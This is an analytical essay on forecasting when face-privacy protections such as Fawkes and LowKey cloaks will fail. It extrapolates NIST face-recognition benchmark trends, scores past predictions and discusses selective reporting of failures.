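A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes many questions, because ten can hardly separate a 70% chance from a 50% one. If each event had an even chance, seven or more out of ten would still happen 17% of the time. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes more than 300 questions. Calibration also isn't enough by itself, since a forecaster who always gives the baseline rate is well calibrated but doesn't show which protections will fail.

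For the street images, the quickest forecast to check is the 60% chance that the blur had already failed in 2026. Training a recognizer on volunteers' blurred faces would settle it within months. The forecast would score 0.16 if the blur had failed and 0.36 if it had held, but either result would be better evidence about the blur than about the forecaster's skill.

### Extending the 2013 to 2018 trend

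NIST's repeat of its 2013 test gives a trend that a forecaster could have extended at the time. The best miss rate at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.001 had halved every 21.5 months. In June 2018 the best program missed 10.7% of people in the new gallery of 12 million. Extending the trend by 33 months, to the date of NIST's March 2021 report, gives

10.7% × 2^(−33/21.5) = 10.7% × 0.345 = 3.7%

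Grother and colleagues reported in 2021 that the two best programs missed between 3% and 5%. The trend also did better than the simple alternatives.

| Method | Forecast for March 2021 |
|---|---|
| No change since June 2018 | 10.7% |
| The slower pace of 2010 to 2013 | About 8% |
| The pace of 2013 to 2018 | 3.7% |
| Reported for the two best programs | 3% to 5% |

A forecaster who gave a 70% chance to "the best miss rate will be below 5%" would have scored 0.09. The question "will it be below 4%?" can't be answered, because NIST gave only a range for the two programs together. Anyone writing a forecasting question has to check first that the expected source will publish a precise enough figure.

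Some of this success was luck. After four months the trend gave 9.4%, but NEC's new program had already reached 5.8%. Restarting the trend from that program in October 2018 gives 2.3% for March 2021, which is too low. The original trend line and the real figures met in 2021 because NEC jumped ahead and progress then slowed.

The test conditions also changed. NIST measured the halving time in a gallery of 1.6 million, with webcam pictures making up 14% of the images, but the forecast applies it to 12 million mugshots. Part of the fall from 10.7% came from NIST's removal of unsuitable pictures in 2020, but it is counted as part of the trend.

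The same method did badly for most individual companies. It predicts a miss rate of 5.5% for Microsoft, which started at 15.8%, and 4.3% for Yitu, which started at 12.4%. In NIST's 2021 comparison of leading programs, all but the two best missed more than 8%. Someone hiding from a searcher with an ordinary good product would have had more protection than the trend suggested.

Twins may also limit how far this measure can fall. In the slides *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) puts identical twins at 0.7% of people in the US and fraternal twins at 2.4%, with 58% of the fraternal twins sharing a sex. So about 2.1% of people have a twin whom software tends to confuse with them. If the gallery holds about one US adult in twenty, it would contain the person's twin in roughly one in 1,000 searches for people outside it. Those searches alone would account for all the false positives allowed at an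 FPIR of 0.001.

The true share is probably lower for older adults, because twin births were rarer before 1980, though a twin of someone with a police record may be more likely than average to have one too. To get fewer false positives than the twins alone cause, an operator has to set the threshold above the twins' scores, which also rejects many true matches. Grother and colleagues' results fit this account. In 2021 the miss rates of the two best programs stayed fairly flat until the threshold allowed only about one false positive in 400 searches, and then rose quickly.

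### The floor under the ranked searches

For searches that only need to rank the right person first, the best miss rate had halved every 13.5 months. At that pace, the rate would fall to 18.4% of its starting value over 33 months, and there are three reasonable choices for the starting rate.

| Starting point, June 2018 | Rate | Forecast for March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The repeat of the 2013 test, 1.6 million people | 0.23% | 0.04% |
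| The new mugshots, 12 million people, as measured | 0.45% | 0.08% |
| The same, after subtracting label errors | 0.27% | 0.05% |

Grother and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the rate was "approaching 0.1%". The trend forecasts 0.08%, close to the reported rate, when it starts from 0.45%, which was measured with a comparable gallery and photographs. The forecast of 0.04% is less than half the reported rate, but it starts from a smaller gallery and easier photographs.

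That near-hit is also misleading. About 0.18 percentage points of the misses measured in 2018 were label errors, which no recognizer could remove. A forecaster who knew this would have extended only the part that software can improve:

forecast = 0.18% + 0.27% × 0.184 = 0.23%

On the 2018 photographs, a rate of 0.08% was impossible however good the software became. NIST's cleaning in 2020 made it possible to measure lower rates. The fairest comparison is probably between the 0.05% that the trend predicts from the cleaned starting point and the reported rate of about 0.1%. If the software did keep to the trend, the other 0.05 percentage points would come from mistakes or unusable pictures left after the cleaning. Slower progress would produce the same figure, and we can't tell from the published rate which explanation is right.

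Cleaning the data can reverse a finding. In 2018, Grother and colleagues reported fewer misses when the gallery held all of a person's earlier photographs than when it held only the latest one. After the 2020 cleaning, searches against the latest photograph alone were more accurate. Anyone who had used the 2018 result to forecast that operators would need several photographs per person would have been relying partly on images of tattoos and T-shirts in the uncleaned data.

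The reports' wording also limits the test. NIST (2020) described the rate as approaching 0.1% in February 2020, before the cleaning and a year before the 2021 report used the same phrase. If the phrase was accurate in 2020, the rate had fallen on schedule, since halving at the forecast pace would take it from 0.27% in June 2018 to about 0.1% by then. But the cleaning and another year of work should then have lowered it further. The phrase is too vague to show whether a forecast is off by a factor of two.

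In the 2025 slides that NIST hosts, Klare asked whether anyone can ever "solve" a picture that every leading program fails on because of its quality, and whether NIST should remove such pictures or give vendors credit for rejecting them. Either change would lower the reported error rate even if the programs did not improve. A forecast should therefore state which photographs it covers and what happens if the tester changes the set.

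### Why the trend can't yet be checked to 2026

The figures published after 2021 don't settle whether the trend has held since then. According to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, a program that NEC submitted in January 2025 had an error rate of 0.07% on 12 million mugshots. The article doesn't give the threshold, which is needed to judge whether that result fits the trend.

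| If the 0.07% counts | Forecast for January 2025 | The trend was |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that didn't rank the right person first | 0.005% to 0.008% | Too fast by a factor of about 9 to 15 |
| Misses at an FPIR of 0.001 | 0.8% | Too slow by a factor of about 12 |

Klare's slides report NIST's search results at an FPIR of 0.003. If NEC's figure uses that looser threshold, neither row applies. Idemia's error rate in February 2023 was 0.12%, also for 12 million people. If both companies reported the same measure, the best rate took about 30 months to halve, slower than either trend from 2013 to 2018. But two announcements from different companies are weak evidence. IDEMIA Public Security's August 2026 announcement gave no miss rate, so it can't extend the series.

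Old photographs give a cruder check that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, using software from 2014, 2024 and 2025.

| Software | Share of stranger pairs that score as high | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cogent, 2014 | 48% | No match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.2% | No match |
| Idemia, 2024 | Under 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
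| Paravision, 2025 | Under 1 in 2 million | Strong match |

The Cogent program rated the two pictures as no more alike than pictures of two random strangers. Ten years later, the same pair produced a match strong enough for an automatic system. The presenter chose this single pair to make a point, but it shows that a photograph that once could not be matched can become matchable as recognizers improve.

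Grother has also been running a small test on himself. He put his 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it using other pictures of himself. His examples of strong matches from 15 programs dating from about 2023 included one picture with sunglasses and one with his head turned 60 degrees. The 2026 examples, from ten programs, included one with his head turned 90 degrees. Still, a search with one picture didn't return his portrait in the top 50, and only one program found him from another, at rank 15. One man's pictures aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but anyone could repeat such a test every year with photographs they have already posted.

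Grother says that a search with recent leading software will succeed if the gallery holds a fairly recent picture, the new image has limited quality problems, and nobody has manipulated it. That last condition excludes cloaked or blurred photographs, so the NIST backtest mainly applies to people who rely on distance, bad lighting or a turned head.

### What people predicted

| Prediction | Could anyone check it? | How it did |
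|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, 2020: Fawkes gives at least 95% protection however the trainer builds the recognizer | Yes, one counterexample is enough | Wrong |
| Ben Zhao, August 2020: training on cloaked pictures will corrupt the recognizer | Yes | Wrong in the laboratory |
| Zhao, August 2020: a user's cloaked pictures will outnumber the old ones and the cloak will then work | Yes, for a stated type of system | Wrong for systems that look for the nearest match |
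| Zhao, August 2020: tools like Fawkes will keep a significant role in the long run | No, it has no date or measure | Nobody can say |
| Grother and colleagues, 2018: further gains in accuracy | Yes, but almost any result fits | Right |
| Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2021: cloaks stop working as recognizers improve | Yes, by testing old files on new recognizers | Partly right, mostly untested |

The 95% in the Fawkes claim is a share of recognition attempts in an experiment, not the probability that the tool will keep working. A cloak that defeats 95% of searches today might have a 10% chance of doing so in five years. The measurements may have been sound for the systems the team tested, but the words "regardless of how trackers train their models" turned them into a forecast about every method anyone might use, and the retrained recognizer of 2021 refuted it. The paper also says, in its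 closing discussion, that the tool isn't future-proof. That caveat would have been more useful to people who downloaded the software than the 95% figure.

Zhao made all three predictions to UChicago CS. On the first two, the 2021 experiments supported his opponent, Clearview's chief executive, at least about what the company could do.

Zhao's long-run prediction could count as right or wrong depending on whether it is judged by the team's updates to Fawkes or by researchers' work on new cloaks. As of August 2025, the team had not updated Fawkes since May 2022, but researchers were still publishing new cloaks.

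In 2018 NIST's researchers were cautious about the pace of progress. They expected further gains whether the "revolution" continued or gave way to slower evolution, and said that more might come from the programs due in October. NIST reported further gains during 2018 in its September 2019 follow-up, and its 2021 report found that development "continues apace". The forecast was right, but even a one-tenth drop in the error rate would have fulfilled it. A forecast such as "an 80% chance that the best miss rate at 12 million people halves by the end of 2020" would have been much more useful to someone relying on a privacy protection, and could have been checked against the published figures.

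Radiya-Dixit and colleagues wrote that cloaks "will inevitably decline as better models are developed". Their own tests of Fawkes and LowKey fit this prediction, but they had seen those results before publishing, so the results can't test it. A fair check would mean running files that people cloaked in 2021 through recognizers released after the paper. The 2026 re-evaluation by Parlayıcı and colleagues doesn't do this, because its cloaks were newer than the recognizers' training collections. The prediction is probably right for most cloaks, because plain ones did badly on recognizers their makers hadn't tuned them on. How many years the decline takes is still unknown.

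### Failures that nobody dates or sees

A protection may have stopped working long before the test that led to a published failure. For example, CLIP could recognize faces through most LowKey cloaks from the month they came out, but the paper showing this came later. The first version of Fawkes was weak from the start, yet people had downloaded the tool 500,000 times by April 2021.

Measurement errors can last even longer. Cloak developers copied four match thresholds that date from 2021, and Parlayıcı and colleagues found them repeated to six decimal places in seven later code bases. No paper in the chain gives a source for them. For five years, anyone who checked a forecast against published protection rates would have used rates measured at the wrong threshold, and usually on the wrong kind of image.

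Treating the test date as the failure date makes protections look more durable than they are. Say that developers release ten cloaks in 2021, and that someone tests them all for the first time in 2026 and finds that six have failed. Counting five years of protection for each gives 6 failures in 50 years, or 12% a year. But if the yearly risk was constant, four survivors out of ten after five years implies

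1 − 0.4^(1/5) = 17% a year

The six failed cloaks stopped working at unknown times during the five years, so the first calculation counts protection they didn't give. A record should therefore list the last date a protection passed a test and the first date it failed. A forecast that falls between those dates can't be scored yet, and counting the protection as "still working" would favor forecasts that were too optimistic.

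Private systems make forecasts harder to check, because a company that learns to read cloaked faces has no reason to announce it. The Fawkes developers noticed the change at Microsoft only because outsiders could upload pictures to its service. They couldn't test Clearview's recognizer that way. If a type of protection fails within ten years 80% of the time, but only half of the failures become public, forecasts of failure will appear to come true 40% of the time. Someone who correctly forecasts 80% will then get a worse average Brier score (0.40) than someone who forecasts 40% (0.24). A forecasting question therefore has to specify whether it covers only published failures or all failures. A person hiding from a capable searcher needs a forecast that covers all failures.

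The record is also very short. The 2021 paper tested three cloaking tools, counting the two versions of Fawkes separately, and at least one recognizer defeated each of them. Even if tools of this kind failed only 37% of the time, all three would fail about one time in twenty. The three tools also rely on the same idea, so their failures aren't independent, and the results don't cover masks or synthetic faces. Three cases are too few to calculate a reliable baseline failure rate, let alone check a forecaster's calibration.

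Finally, researchers choose which results to publish. If ten groups try to break a cloak and four succeed, the cloak's true failure rate is 40%. If all four of those groups publish but only two of the other six do, the published failure rate is 67%. Tool developers have the opposite incentive and may leave out the recognizers that defeated their tools. Company announcements are also selective. NEC's announcement described the three categories in which its program came first, and Biometric Update added that the program was second in the other five on the leaderboard.

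Testers can reduce this by publishing the protected files, the recognizers, the threshold and the test date before running the test, then reporting the result whatever it is. NIST's benchmarks already work partly this way, and it publishes poor results alongside good ones. Nobody runs an equivalent benchmark for protected photographs. One that started with files people cloaked, blurred or masked in 2026 would cost little and would give forecasters five years of dated results by 2031.
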